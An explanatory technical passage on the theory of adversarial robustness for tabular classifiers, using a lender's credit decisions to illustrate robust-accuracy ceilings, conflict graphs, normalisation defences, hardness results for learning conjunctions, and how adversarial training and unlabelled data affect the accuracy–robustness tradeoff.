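With three labels, the best classifier may have to answer at random. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, let $q_i$ be the probability that a classifier is right about row $i$ under the worst attack. They then solve

$$\max_q \sum_i p_i\, q_i \qquad \text{subject to} \quad q_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i \in e} q_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every } e,$$

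where $e$ runs over every set of differently labelled rows whose reaches all share a row. The constraint holds because the probabilities of the different labels at the shared row can't add up to more than 1.

Suppose a lender sorts applications into "approve", "refer" and "refuse", and receives one kind of application for each label, all equally common. An attacker can change applications of any two kinds into the same form, but no form can be reached from all three. A deterministic classifier can be right about only one kind under attack, so its robust accuracy is at most 33 percent. A classifier that picks between the two possible labels with equal probability on each shared form is right about every kind half the time, which gives 50 percent. If the attacker can change all three kinds into one common form, the limit is 33 percent even for a randomized classifier.

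With two labels, by contrast, random answers never raise the highest robust accuracy, though they can reach the points on the line between the corners of the frontier. With more than two labels, pairing also stops working, and finding the best classifier without random answers becomes NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

In practice, the complication may be small. Dai and colleagues computed limits for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. At one budget they found about 3 million sets of three images with a common overlap and 10 million sets of four, but including these sets did not change the result from pairs alone. Most tables in this field have only two labels, so pairs are usually enough. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) covers loss functions other than the error count.

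### Attackers who rewrite rows

In one special case, the conflict graph splits into separate groups and the best defence is simple. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, study an attacker who can rewrite an input into equivalent ones any number of times. They call this attacker "relational", and a later version of the paper is titled *Robust Learning Against Relational Adversaries*. The word refers to a relation in the logical sense, not to relational databases. Here the relation is the set of pairs $(x, z)$ such that the attacker can turn $x$ into $z$ in one step. The reach of a row is everything the attacker can turn it into through a chain of such steps.

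Suppose first that the attacker can undo every step. The rows then fall into groups within which any row can become any other. A classifier that gives two different answers within a group is wrong about every row of that group under attack, because the attacker can always move to the row with the wrong answer. It can only be robust by giving the whole group one label. A lender can guarantee this by picking one row from each group as its normal form and replacing every row with the normal form of its group, both before training and before each prediction. This is unrelated to the normal forms of database design. Any classifier is then robust, however the lender trains it, and the best it can do is to give each group its most common label. Its accuracy is

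$$\sum_{G} \max_{\ell} \Pr(x \in G,\; y = \ell),$$

with or without an attack.

This defence loses accuracy when members of the same group have different labels. For example, 80 loans might differ only in their stated purpose, which applicants can choose freely.

| Stated purpose | Repaid | Not repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 | 10 |
| Old debts | 15 | 25 |
| Together | 45 | 35 |

A classifier that uses the purpose approves the first group and refuses the second, and it classifies 55 of the 80 loans correctly. Without the purpose, it approves everybody and gets 45 right. A robust classifier can't use the purpose at all, so it can't avoid this loss of 10 loans. If most of the loans for old debts had also been repaid, both classifiers would approve everybody, and robustness wouldn't reduce accuracy. Merging spellings such as "car" and "automobile" doesn't reduce accuracy either if both predict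 the same outcome. Accuracy falls when the merged rows have different most common labels.

Normalising can lower robust accuracy when the attacker can't undo the steps. Suppose that 10 percent of applications leave the purpose blank and are bad, 55 percent say "car" and are good, and 35 percent say "business" and are bad. The only change an applicant can make is to fill in a blank purpose, with either value. Wang and colleagues define groups by chains of steps in either direction, so all three kinds belong to one group, although a "car" form can never become a "business" form. If every form in the group must get the same label, the best choice is to approve them all, which gives an accuracy of 55 percent. A classifier that approves "car" and refuses the rest has a clean accuracy of 100 percent and a robust accuracy of 90 percent, because it misclassifies only the blank forms under attack.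 For the four kinds of application at the start of this section, normalising doesn't reduce the best robust accuracy. It merges A, B and C, refuses them all, and has 80 percent accuracy on both measures. But a lender who would prefer 100 percent clean accuracy and 60 percent robust accuracy can't achieve that by normalising.

Normalising also makes no sense against an attacker with a small budget. Suppose applicants can overstate their income by up to 5 percent. One applicant can report 2,100 instead of 2,000, another can report 2,205 instead of 2,100, and so on up the scale. These small steps link all incomes into one group, even though no single applicant can move far. Normalising would then delete the income column, which is much more than robustness requires. Handling limits of this kind requires the full conflict graph.

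Wang and colleagues tested normalisation on classifiers that identify the author of source code, rather than on tables. The attacker disguises the author by rewriting the code without changing what it does, for example by turning one kind of loop into another. Normalising the code raised accuracy under attack by more than 45 percent compared with adversarial training. It added less than 12 hours to training time, while adversarial training added more than 20 days. The attacks came from an earlier study and the normaliser was built around the same rewrites, so the result provides little evidence about rewrites the defender has not anticipated. A lender who normalises spellings but forgets about abbreviations would have the same problem.

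### When no rows conflict

If a table has no conflicts, the lightest cover is empty, and some classifier labels every row correctly with and without an attack. Yang and colleagues describe one such classifier for the case where classes lie at least $2r$ apart and the attacker can move an input by up to $r$. It gives each input the label of the nearest class.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. For each class $k$, let $d_k(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input of that class. If an attacker moves an input $x$ with true label $y$ to a point $x'$ at most $r$ away, then $d_y(x') \le r$, because $x$ itself belongs to class $y$. Every input of another class is at least $2r$ from $x$, so it is at least $r$ from $x'$. Class $y$ therefore remains the nearest, except for a possible tie when both distances equal $r$. The distances also change slowly as the input moves, and Yang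 and colleagues think that robust networks need the same property.

After excluding a few images, they found that the gap between classes in all four of their collections was at least three times the size of the usual attack. The theorem requires only twice that size. Bhagoji and colleagues reached a consistent result for attackers who can change every pixel by a small amount, calculating a lower bound of zero on robust error at nearly every attack size they tried.

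Experiments with neural networks support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues trained a network adversarially until it correctly classified about 99.8 percent of the unaltered training images and about 93 percent of the attacked ones, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust on those images. On new images, the network's clean accuracy was only 83.5 percent and its robust accuracy only 43.5 percent. They also tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, on photographs of house numbers. With one training method, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 percent and robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 percent. Both could rise only because the network without dropout was below the frontier.

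The lender with the audited credit file does not contradict the separation theorem, because the bell curves of its two classes overlap. The theorem is also consistent with the limits for such overlapping classes, and both depend on how much of the data is in conflict.

### Are tables separated?

Conflicts are likely to be more common in tables than in images. The distance used for these image collections is the largest difference in any single pixel value. A small colour photograph has about 3,000 of these values, so two photographs have many more chances to differ widely in at least one value than two rows of an eight-column table, which have only eight.

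Tables can also contain identical rows with different labels, which conflict even without an attacker. If ten identical applications led to seven repaid loans and three defaults, every classifier gets at least three of them wrong. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) and *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) use this minimum, added up over all sets of identical rows, to shorten their searches for the best simple classifier. Coarse categories make such rows more common, because incomes of 2,100 and 2,900 become the same value in a table that records only "2,000 to 3,000". These conflicts lower the maximum clean accuracy as well as the maximum robust accuracy, so they don't create a trade-off by themselves, but they do rule out the perfect classifier of the separation theorem.

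The effect of an attack on the highest possible accuracy varies between real tables. Vos and Verwer let an attacker shift every column by up to a tenth of its range. This had no effect on the highest possible accuracy for a table about faults in printing cylinders, but for a table of blood donors, no classifier could beat one that always predicts the larger class.

In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) removed the fewest training rows needed to leave rows with different labels at least twice the attacker's budget apart. The removed rows form a lightest cover, so the share that remains is the highest robust accuracy any classifier can have on the training rows.

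| Table | Training rows | Ceiling, shifts of 10% of the range | Ceiling, shifts of 30% of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 483 | 100% | 98% |
| Australian credit | 490 | 99% | 93% |
| Forest cover | 2,000 | 95% | 71% |
| Diabetes | 568 | 94% | 67% |

The breast cancer table is almost as well separated as the image collections. The diabetes table isn't separated even for the smaller budget, and for the larger one, the best possible robust accuracy is barely above the roughly 65 percent that a classifier gets by labeling everyone healthy.

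These figures assume an attacker who can shift every numeric column at once, including age, and who attacks rows of both classes. The attacker can't use yes/no columns, because two rows that differ in one are a full range apart and never conflict at these budgets. A real applicant can't change age but can often change a few yes/no answers, so the ceilings for a realistic attacker could be higher or lower.

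On some tables, existing methods already reach the best possible robust accuracy. Vos and Verwer computed the most robust decision trees of limited size for eight tables. In some cases, a tree that applies only one or two tests to each row did as well on the training rows as any model could at the same attack budget. By contrast, a network that Dai and colleagues trained to tell images of planes, birds and ships apart still got about 60 percent of them wrong under attack, at a budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero.

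Vos and Verwer also used the ceiling to choose attack budgets that make experiments fairer. Comparing defences is pointless if the budget is so small that the attacker has no effect, or so large that the best model ignores its input. For each table, they chose three budgets, at which the ceiling lay a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along its range.

The 2019 study also uses row removal as a defence, called adversarial pruning, which trains an ordinary classifier on the remaining rows. For the diabetes table, the study used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each row the label of the most similar training row. With the 30 percent budget, pruning raised the average change needed to overturn a correct prediction from 3.5 to 16.4 percent of a column's range, while clean accuracy fell from 69.5 to 66 percent. On the Australian credit table, the average change rose from 15.1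 to 24.9 percent and clean accuracy rose from 80.5 to 82 percent. The study measured clean accuracy on 200 rows, so the accuracy differences amount to seven and three rows. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) gives conditions under which a classifier trained on pruned data approaches the most robust one possible as the table grows.

### Checking a table, and what a sample hides

The first step in checking a table is to specify who the attacker is, which columns they can change and by how much, and which constraints an altered row must satisfy. The next step is to find the conflicts. Bhagoji and colleagues count two images as conflicting if they are no more than twice the attacker's budget apart, because the attacker can then move both to the point halfway between them. In a table, that halfway point may not be a valid row. There is no value between "yes" and "no", and a row halfway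 between two loans may have an instalment that doesn't match its term. It is safer to look for a valid row that the attacker can reach from both original rows.

The search is easier if only bad applicants cheat, because a bad row then conflicts with a good one only if the bad applicant can alter their application to match it exactly. Checking every pair in a table of 8,000 good loans and 2,000 bad ones takes 16 million comparisons, which a laptop can do. The heaviest pairing of conflicting rows then gives the highest robust accuracy the table allows.

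The ceiling applies only to the rows in the table, and it can be higher than the accuracy a lender could achieve on future applicants. Suppose that 1,000 applicants each report an income to the cent, that no two incomes are the same, and that a coin toss decides whether each applicant repays. No classifier can be right about more than 50 percent of new applicants on average. But because no two rows are identical, the calculation gives a ceiling of 100 percent when there is no attacker. If the table instead records income in ten bands of 100 people each, the ceiling is about 54 percent, because one label will usually be slightly more common in each band by chance.

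The calculated ceiling is too high on average, because the best classifier for a sample generally fits chance patterns in that sample. The ceiling also falls, on average, as rows are added, so a simple test is to repeat the calculation on a quarter, half and all of the rows. If the ceiling is still falling between half and all of the rows, the true ceiling is probably lower. The separation between classes in the image collections may also be overestimated because the samples are limited, although Yang and colleagues argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare, since the test images were also far from training images of other classes.

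Errors in the data can instead make the best robust accuracy look lower than it is. In the house-number collection, one duplicated image with two different labels reduced the smallest distance between classes to zero. After Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 images, that distance was three times the size of the usual attack. The smallest distance is therefore a poor summary for a table with a few wrong labels. The weight of the lightest cover is much less sensitive to them, because one bad row can add no more than its own weight. But if many labels are wrong, the cover will count them all as unavoidable errors.

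A sample tends to make the ceiling look too high, so a low ceiling on a carefully labelled table is stronger evidence than a high one. If the ceiling for a realistic attacker is 70 percent, no model is likely to do much better on future applicants. If the ceiling is 99 percent and the best model scores 70, the method may be at fault, or the table may be too small to show the conflicts. A classifier close to the ceiling may also exist but be impossible to learn from the available rows. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* proves that, for a broad family of distributions and a certain range of budgets, no learning method can approach both the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy at the fastest possible rates as training rows accumulate.

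## Tables of yes/no columns and what no learner can achieve

A robust classifier may exist even though no learner can find it from the available rows. The sharpest results on this are for tables in which every column is yes or no, so a row is a string of $n$ ones and zeros. The attacker can flip up to $r$ of these values. A fixed rule $c$ gives every possible row its true label, so identical rows never have different labels. A classifier $h$ that matches $c$ everywhere therefore has a clean accuracy of 100 percent.

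### Which label counts after an attack

Robust error, as defined so far, compares the prediction for the altered row with the label of the original row. One can also compare it with the true label of the altered row. If $B_r(x)$ is the set of rows within $r$ flips of $x$, the two versions are

$$R^{\text{orig}}_r(h) = \Pr_x\big[\exists z \in B_r(x): h(z) \ne c(x)\big], \qquad R^{\text{new}}_r(h) = \Pr_x\big[\exists z \in B_r(x): h(z) \ne c(z)\big].$$

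*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) calls the first "corrupted instance" risk and the second "error-region" risk. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls them "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball".

Suppose a lender runs three checks, all eight combinations of results are equally common, and only applicants who pass all three repay. The attacker can flip one result. If predictions are judged by the original labels, the true rule fails on the row with three passes, which the attacker can turn into a refusal, and on the three rows with a single failed check, which the attacker can turn into an approval. Its robust accuracy is therefore 50 percent. Refusing everybody is wrong on only one row in eight, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 87.5 percent. Only the true rule has a clean accuracy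 of 100 percent, so achieving that means accepting lower robust accuracy. Rules that output yes when every column in a chosen set is yes are called monotone conjunctions. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) proves that when all rows are equally likely and the attacker has one flip, every such rule has a higher original-label error than refusing everybody.

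The true rule makes no errors at any budget when predictions are scored against the labels of the altered rows. It has the best clean accuracy and the best robustness, so the frontier is a single point at 100 percent on both. Theorems that use this definition therefore can't show that robustness requires a loss of clean accuracy. They limit how robust an imperfect classifier can be, or how well a learner can do with limited information.

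The original label suits forged checks, and the altered row's label suits applicants who really meet a missing requirement. The original-label version is easier to use because a lender can compute it from its own table. The other version requires the true labels of rows that nobody has seen.

### From 1 percent error to 50

Diochnos and colleagues assume that all $2^n$ rows are equally likely and judge errors by the altered row's label. Let

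$$V(k,\lambda) = 2^{-n}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i} + \lambda\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1,$$

which is the share of rows with fewer than $k$ ones, plus a fraction $\lambda$ of those with exactly $k$. Their theorem is that if a classifier has a clean error of $\mu = V(k,\lambda) > 0$, then

$$R^{\text{new}}_r(h) \ge V(k+r,\lambda).$$

The attack succeeds on exactly those rows that lie within $r$ flips of a row the classifier gets wrong, so the theorem depends on how small the neighbourhood of a set of errors can be. A ball consists of all rows within some number of flips of a central row. By an isoperimetric inequality due to Harper and Nigmatullin in the 1960s, among all sets of a given size, a ball gains the fewest rows when all rows one flip away are added. If the centre is the row of all zeros, the ball contains the rows with few 1s, and each flip allowed to the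 attacker adds the rows with one more 1. Applying the inequality $r$ times gives the theorem.

The number of ones in a random row averages $n/2$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. A ball containing 1 percent of all rows ends about 2.33 standard deviations below the average. To grow until it contains half of them, it needs about $2.33 \times \sqrt{n}/2$ flips, or $1.17\sqrt{n}$. Diochnos and colleagues give these constants for a classifier with a clean error of 1 percent:

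| Attacker's goal | Flips needed, large $n$ | Flips needed, any $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% error | $1.17\sqrt{n}$ | $1.52\sqrt{n}$ |
| 99% error | $2.34\sqrt{n}$ | $3.04\sqrt{n}$ |
| 100% error (average flips per row) | $1.17\sqrt{n}$ | $1.53\sqrt{n}$ |

These are upper limits, since an attacker needs fewer flips when the classifier's errors are more scattered. For 100 columns, the theorem gives sharper values than the formulas for any $n$. A ball containing one percent of all rows includes every row with at most 37 ones and most rows with 38. With 12 flips, the attacker reaches most rows with 50 ones, and the error is at least 53 percent. With 24 flips, it is at least 99 percent. The corresponding values from the formulas for any $n$ are 15.2 and 30.3 flips.

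Higher clean accuracy raises the number of flips at which the theorem guarantees an error of 50 percent. If the classifier is wrong about only one row in 10,000, that number is 19 instead of 12. The result is weak for narrow tables. With 20 columns and a clean error of 1 percent, guaranteeing an error of 50 percent takes 6 flips, almost a third of the row.

The same inequality implies a severe trade-off if errors are judged by the original labels. Suppose half of all rows are good and a classifier for 100 columns has a clean accuracy of 99 percent. It must approve at least 49 percent of rows and refuse at least 49 percent. With 12 flips, an attacker can turn at least 99.1 percent of rows into approved ones, and at least 99.1 percent into refused ones. Robust accuracy is therefore below 2 percent, while a classifier that approves every row has clean and robust accuracy of 50 percent.

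Diochnos and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the two definitions give different results. They trained a standard algorithm for monotone conjunctions on 7,232 random rows with 100 columns. The algorithm starts by requiring a yes in every column and drops a column whenever a good row has a no there. If the true rule requires 20 columns, only about one row in a million is good, so the training data almost never includes a good row and the algorithm keeps requiring all 100 columns. Its clean error is still below 0.01 percent because nearly every row is bad. An attacker needs about 50 flips on average to cause an error as judged by the original label, because every missing yes must be filled in. When the error is judged by the altered row's label, about 10 flips are enough, because they fill in the 20 columns the true rule requires and the classifier still labels the row bad.

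### Rules that the table cannot tell apart

Suppose the columns "employed", "has payslips" and "pays income tax" agree in every past application. Whether an applicant repays depends on just one of them, but a learner cannot tell which from any number of such rows. A classifier can use any of the three and still have a clean accuracy of 100 percent.

When an attacker who can flip one column changes "employed", the rules based on "employed" and "has payslips" give the altered row different labels, so any classifier is wrong about that row under one of the two rules. If each rule is equally likely to be the true one and predictions are judged by the altered row's label, every learner has an expected robust error of at least 50 percent. A majority vote of the three columns is right before and after any single flip if predictions are judged by the original label instead.

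Gourdeau and colleagues prove the impossibility with two such columns. Their main tool is an inequality that holds for any two rules $c_1$ and $c_2$ and any classifier $h$:

$$R^{\text{new}}_r(c_1,c_2) \le R^{\text{new}}_r(h,c_1) + R^{\text{new}}_r(h,c_2).$$

The second argument is the rule that supplies the true labels. Wherever the two rules disagree, $h$ must disagree with at least one of them. If the rules have high robust error against each other but look the same in the training table, no learner can do well under both.

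They then extend the result to almost every class of rules. An algorithm efficiently $r$-robustly learns a class if a number of random rows polynomial in $n$, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$ is enough for it to output, with probability greater than $1-\delta$, a classifier with $R^{\text{new}}_r < \epsilon$. This must hold for every rule in the class, every permitted distribution, and all positive $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. They prove that if every distribution is permitted and the attacker can flip even a single value, a class is efficiently robustly learnable only if it is trivial, meaning that for each $n$ it contains at most two rules and they differ on every row.

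The proof starts with two rules that agree on one row and disagree on another. Changing the first row into the second, one column at a time, leads to a row $z$ on which the rules still agree but a single flip makes them disagree. The proof then uses a distribution in which the columns the rules depend on almost always have the same values as in $z$. A sample of polynomial size has a fair chance of containing only rows on which the rules agree, yet most new rows are one flip away from a disagreement. Applying the inequality to this distribution completes the proof.

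Gourdeau describes the distribution in this proof as "quite unnatural". That objection is less convincing for tables, where columns that nearly duplicate each other are common. But an integrity constraint can remove the problem. If the lender rejects any application in which employment, payslips and income tax don't all match, the attacker has to flip all three columns together, and the competing rules still agree on the altered row. The impossibility result applies only if a pattern holds in past data and an attacker can break it.

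### A threshold near log n

Robust learning can take too much data even when the distribution is well-behaved. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, under the uniform distribution, monotone conjunctions are efficiently $r$-robustly learnable if $r$ is at most a constant multiple of $\log n$, but not if $r$ grows faster than $\log n$.

The negative result uses two conjunctions that each require $2r$ columns and share none. A random row satisfies each with probability $2^{-2r}$. If $r$ grows faster than $\log n$, a sample of polynomial size will probably contain no row that satisfies either, so every label is "bad" under both rules. Yet at least half of all rows have a yes in at least $r$ of the second rule's columns. The attacker can change the rest to yes with at most $r$ flips, which makes the row good under the second rule and, in nearly every case, leaves it bad under the first.

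With 100 columns and 10 flips, each conjunction requires 20 columns. In a sample of 100,000 rows, there is an 83 percent chance that every row is bad under both rules. At least 59 percent of rows are within 10 flips of a row on which the two rules disagree. If the true rule is equally likely to be either, every learner therefore has an expected robust error of at least 24 percent, although a classifier that refuses everybody has a clean error of one in a million. The difficulty arises because good rows are rare. A loan table in which most people repay has plenty of both labels, so this particular proof doesn't apply to it.

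The positive result uses the same elimination algorithm as the experiment with 7,232 rows, with no adversarial training. If the true rule requires few columns, good rows are common enough for the algorithm to find the rule exactly. If it requires many, a typical bad row is missing more of them than the attacker can fill in. The algorithm never drops a column that the true rule requires, so it can only be wrong about good rows, and the attacker can rarely turn a bad row into a good one.

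*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower bound on the required data in terms of the budget. When the budget $r$ grows with $n$, every $r$-robust learner of monotone conjunctions needs at least $2^{\kappa r}$ rows under the uniform distribution, for any constant $\kappa < 2$ and large enough $n$. Each extra flip can therefore multiply the required data almost fourfold. The same lower bound applies to any class that contains these conjunctions, including linear classifiers.

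They also extend the positive result to decision lists. A decision list, like a bank's written lending policy, applies tests in a fixed order, and the first test that a row meets decides its label. If each test combines at most $k$ conditions, for a fixed $k$, polynomially many rows are enough against $\log n$ flips. But the degree of their polynomial in $n$ is of order $k\,8^k(1+\alpha)^{2k^2}$, where $\alpha$ is 1 for uniform rows. For uniform rows and two conditions per test, that expression is 32,768. The theorem shows that the required data doesn't grow exponentially with the number of columns, but the bound is too large to help a lender decide how many rows to collect.

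These bounds also depend on which label is used to judge errors on an altered row. According to Gourdeau and colleagues, Omar Montasser and others gave upper bounds in 2019 on the data needed when the original row's label is used, but the techniques do not carry over to using the altered row's own label.

### Learners that can ask questions

If random rows can't distinguish between two rules, a learner might ask for the labels of other rows. If it can get the true label of any row, it can find a monotone conjunction exactly by starting from the row with a yes in every column, changing one column at a time to no, and checking whether the label changes. The resulting classifier is right on every row, so it is also robust to any number of flips. However, a lender can't find out whether an imaginary applicant would have repaid. Asking about made-up rows makes more sense when the label follows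 from a written policy that an expert can apply.

*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that can only ask about rows close to those in their sample. Asking for the labels of nearby rows doesn't raise the $\log n$ threshold for conjunctions under the uniform distribution. The total number of rows and questions the learner needs still grows exponentially with the attacker's budget.

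It does help to allow a stronger kind of question, in which the learner submits a classifier and a training row and asks whether the classifier agrees with the true rule on every row within $q$ flips of that row. If it doesn't, the learner receives a row on which they disagree. When $q$ equals the attacker's budget $r$, a learner can robustly learn conjunctions under any distribution, and the number of rows and questions it needs grows only linearly in $n$. For monotone conjunctions over 100 columns, the general bound gives about 1,450 rows for a robust error of at most 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, and the elimination algorithm then needs at most about 1,550 questions. Without questions, 100,000 rows were not enough to reach that level against 10 flips.

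If $q$ is even one less than $r$, the guarantee no longer holds for all distributions. Suppose every row in the data has a no in every column. One rule requires a yes in each of the first $r$ columns, and another requires a yes in each of the first $r+1$. No row within $q$ flips of the data satisfies either rule, so every question gets the same answer under both. But the attacker can change the first $r$ columns to yes, and the rules disagree on the resulting row.

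Gourdeau and colleagues compare these questions to adversarial training, in which an attacker supplies rows that the classifier gets wrong. However, the learner here needs the true label of each altered row, whereas ordinary adversarial training reuses the original label. If predictions are judged against the altered row's true label, reusing the original can teach the classifier errors.

Finding a robust classifier can also take too much computing time, whichever label counts as correct. In their 2019 paper, Gourdeau and colleagues start from a learning problem that no fast algorithm can solve. They copy each column $2r+1$ times and add a column containing the label. An ordinary learner reads the label column and gets 100 percent clean accuracy. An attacker can flip that column, so a robust learner has to solve the original hard problem. A classifier that is both accurate and robust exists,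 because a majority vote over the copies recovers every original column, but no fast algorithm can find it.

### How far real tables are from uniform

Diochnos and colleagues say that their results don't cover the distributions behind images, voices or "other practically interesting data". Tables of loans differ from uniformly random rows in several ways. For example, a loan purpose with ten categories becomes ten yes/no columns, exactly one of which is yes, so only 10 of the 1,024 combinations are valid and changing the purpose takes two flips.

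Correlated columns can limit how much an attacker increases a classifier's error. Suppose a table's 100 columns consist of four independent facts, each copied 25 times. If each fact is equally likely to be yes or no, the table contains 16 equally likely kinds of row, and any two kinds differ in at least 25 columns. A classifier that is wrong about one kind and right about every other possible row has a clean error of 6 percent. An attacker with 12 flips can't increase that error, because 12 flips can't turn any other kind of row into the misclassified one. In a uniform table, the same clean error and budget would guarantee a robust error of at least 80 percent.

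Columns that the attacker can't change have a similar effect. Seven such yes/no columns have 128 possible combinations of values. If a classifier makes errors only on rows with one of these combinations, its error rate in an otherwise uniform table is at most 0.8 percent, both on clean data and after the attacker flips any number of the other columns. The $\sqrt{n}$ result requires that the attacker can change every column.

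The positive results of Gourdeau and colleagues allow somewhat more realistic data. They cover log-Lipschitz distributions, in which changing one column of a row changes the row's probability by at most a constant factor $\alpha$. This permits some correlation between columns and unequal numbers of yes and no. But every possible row must have a positive probability, so even one integrity constraint that rules out some rows violates the requirement.

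Rare values are also a problem. If 2 percent of applicants have a past default, $\alpha$ must be at least 49. The formula in the proof then gives a sample size of more than 100 billion rows for identifying a conjunction of five columns out of 100 with 95 percent confidence. A learner may well need far fewer rows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that fewer are enough.

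## Accuracy lost because the training table is small

Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists and every altered training row has the correct label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proves this for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. The loss occurs because there are too few training rows, so it disappears once the table is large enough.

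### One customer and three columns

Suppose a bank wants to predict the credit score an expert would give a customer from savings in an outside account ($x_1$), the number of transfers this month ($x_2$) and savings in the main account ($x_3$), each measured from its average. The score equals total savings, $x_1 + x_3$, but the bank doesn't know this. A customer can move one unit of money from the main account to the outside account, which lowers $x_3$ by 1 and raises $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 1. Total savings stay the same, so the score does too.

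The bank has a single training row, $(0,0,1)$, with a score of 1. Raghunathan and colleagues study a learner that picks, from the many rules that fit this row, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. That rule gives the main account a weight of 1 and the other columns a weight of 0. Adversarial training adds the altered row $(1,1,0)$, also with a score of 1. The weights of the outside account and the transfers must now add up to 1, so the learner sets each to one half.

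We assume that the columns are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 for transfers and 1 for outside savings.

| Rule | Weights | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary training | 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| Adversarial training | ½, ½, 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The errors are average squared errors, and the robust error assumes that each customer moves the money whenever that makes the prediction worse. Adversarial training makes the rule robust, because the rule's prediction no longer changes when money moves. But the altered row shows only that the two columns together account for one unit, and the learner wrongly assigns half of that unit to the transfers. Because customers differ widely in their transfers, this mistake affects ordinary rows more than ignoring outside savings did.

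If the true weights of the first two columns are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and their average squares are $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the altered row raises clean error exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

For the bank, this means $\lambda_2 > 3\lambda_1$, which holds because 4 is greater than 3. If both true weights are positive and neither is more than three times the other, the altered row never does harm.

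For any number of columns, Raghunathan and colleagues split what the ordinary rule misses into a part $v$ that the altered rows reveal and a part $w$ that remains unknown. The reduction in clean error is

$$v^{\top}\Sigma v + 2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v,$$

where $\Sigma$ describes the spread and correlation of the columns. The first term is the benefit of learning $v$ and is never negative. The second can be negative, because correcting one part of an error may expose another part that had been cancelling it. For the bank, the terms are 1.25 and $-1.5$, so clean error rises by 0.25.

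One more training row would reverse the result. If the bank also had a customer with one transfer more than average, average savings and a score of 0, adversarial training would find the true rule, while ordinary training would still give the outside account no weight. In general, adversarial training does not reduce accuracy once the training rows and their altered copies together determine every weight.

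Harm also cannot occur when the columns are uncorrelated and all have the same spread. The bank could therefore prevent it by dividing each column by its standard deviation, a routine step in preparing a table. In the original units, the learner would then give the outside account a weight of 0.8 and the transfers 0.2, and clean error would fall to 0.2. If the columns were correlated, the bank would also have to remove the correlations.

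The theorem shows that adversarial training can do harm even when the labels are correct and the true rule is robust. It concerns squared error and one particular learner, so it cannot be used to predict how many points of accuracy a classifier will lose.

### Using rows without labels

The bank may know the spread of its columns from customers whom no expert has scored. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use such rows in a method called robust self-training:

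1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled rows.
2. Use its predictions as labels for the unlabelled rows.
3. Train a new classifier adversarially on both sets.

In the savings example, the linear version still requires that moving money not change the prediction. Among the rules that meet this requirement, it picks the one whose predictions on unlabelled customers are closest to the ordinary rule's. A weight on transfers changes these predictions a lot, so the method again arrives at 0.8 and 0.2, and clean and robust error are both 0.2.

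Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited unlabelled rows and noiseless labels, the linear version of robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary rule it starts from, and its robust error equals its clean error. It can still have a higher clean error than plain adversarial training. If the score depended on transfers instead of outside savings, the clean errors would be 4 for ordinary training, 3.2 for robust self-training and 1.25 for adversarial training.

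The evidence for classifiers comes from images. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues reported these results for CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra unlabelled images and the usual attack budget:

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |

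Robust self-training improved both accuracy and robustness over adversarial training, which shows that adversarial training on the labelled images alone had not reached the best possible tradeoff. However, ordinary self-training on the same extra images was 4.6 points more accurate than robust self-training on clean images. At smaller perturbation budgets, robust self-training had higher clean accuracy than ordinary training on the labelled images at every training-set size tested.

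*VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones, found that the newest robust models come closer to ordinary models in accuracy than the early ones did, but are still much less accurate on harder datasets.

Lenders often have unlabelled rows. Loans that are still running have no outcome yet, and they come from much the same population as finished loans. Rejected applications are also unlabelled, but they differ systematically from approved loans, so a classifier trained on approved loans may label them badly. Carmon and colleagues showed in a simple model that if only half of the unlabelled rows are relevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant rows, and so four times as many unlabelled rows in total, as it would if all of them were relevant.

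### How many rows robustness takes

A small table also limits robust accuracy directly. If an attacker can shift each of the lender's 900 behavioural columns by 0.05, the columns' plain average withstands the attack 93 percent of the time, but using it requires knowing that all the columns are equally informative. A lender that doesn't know this could learn a weight for each column by averaging the column over the training rows, with the signs reversed for bad applicants. This gives approximately the following accuracies.

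| Training rows | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91% | 56% |
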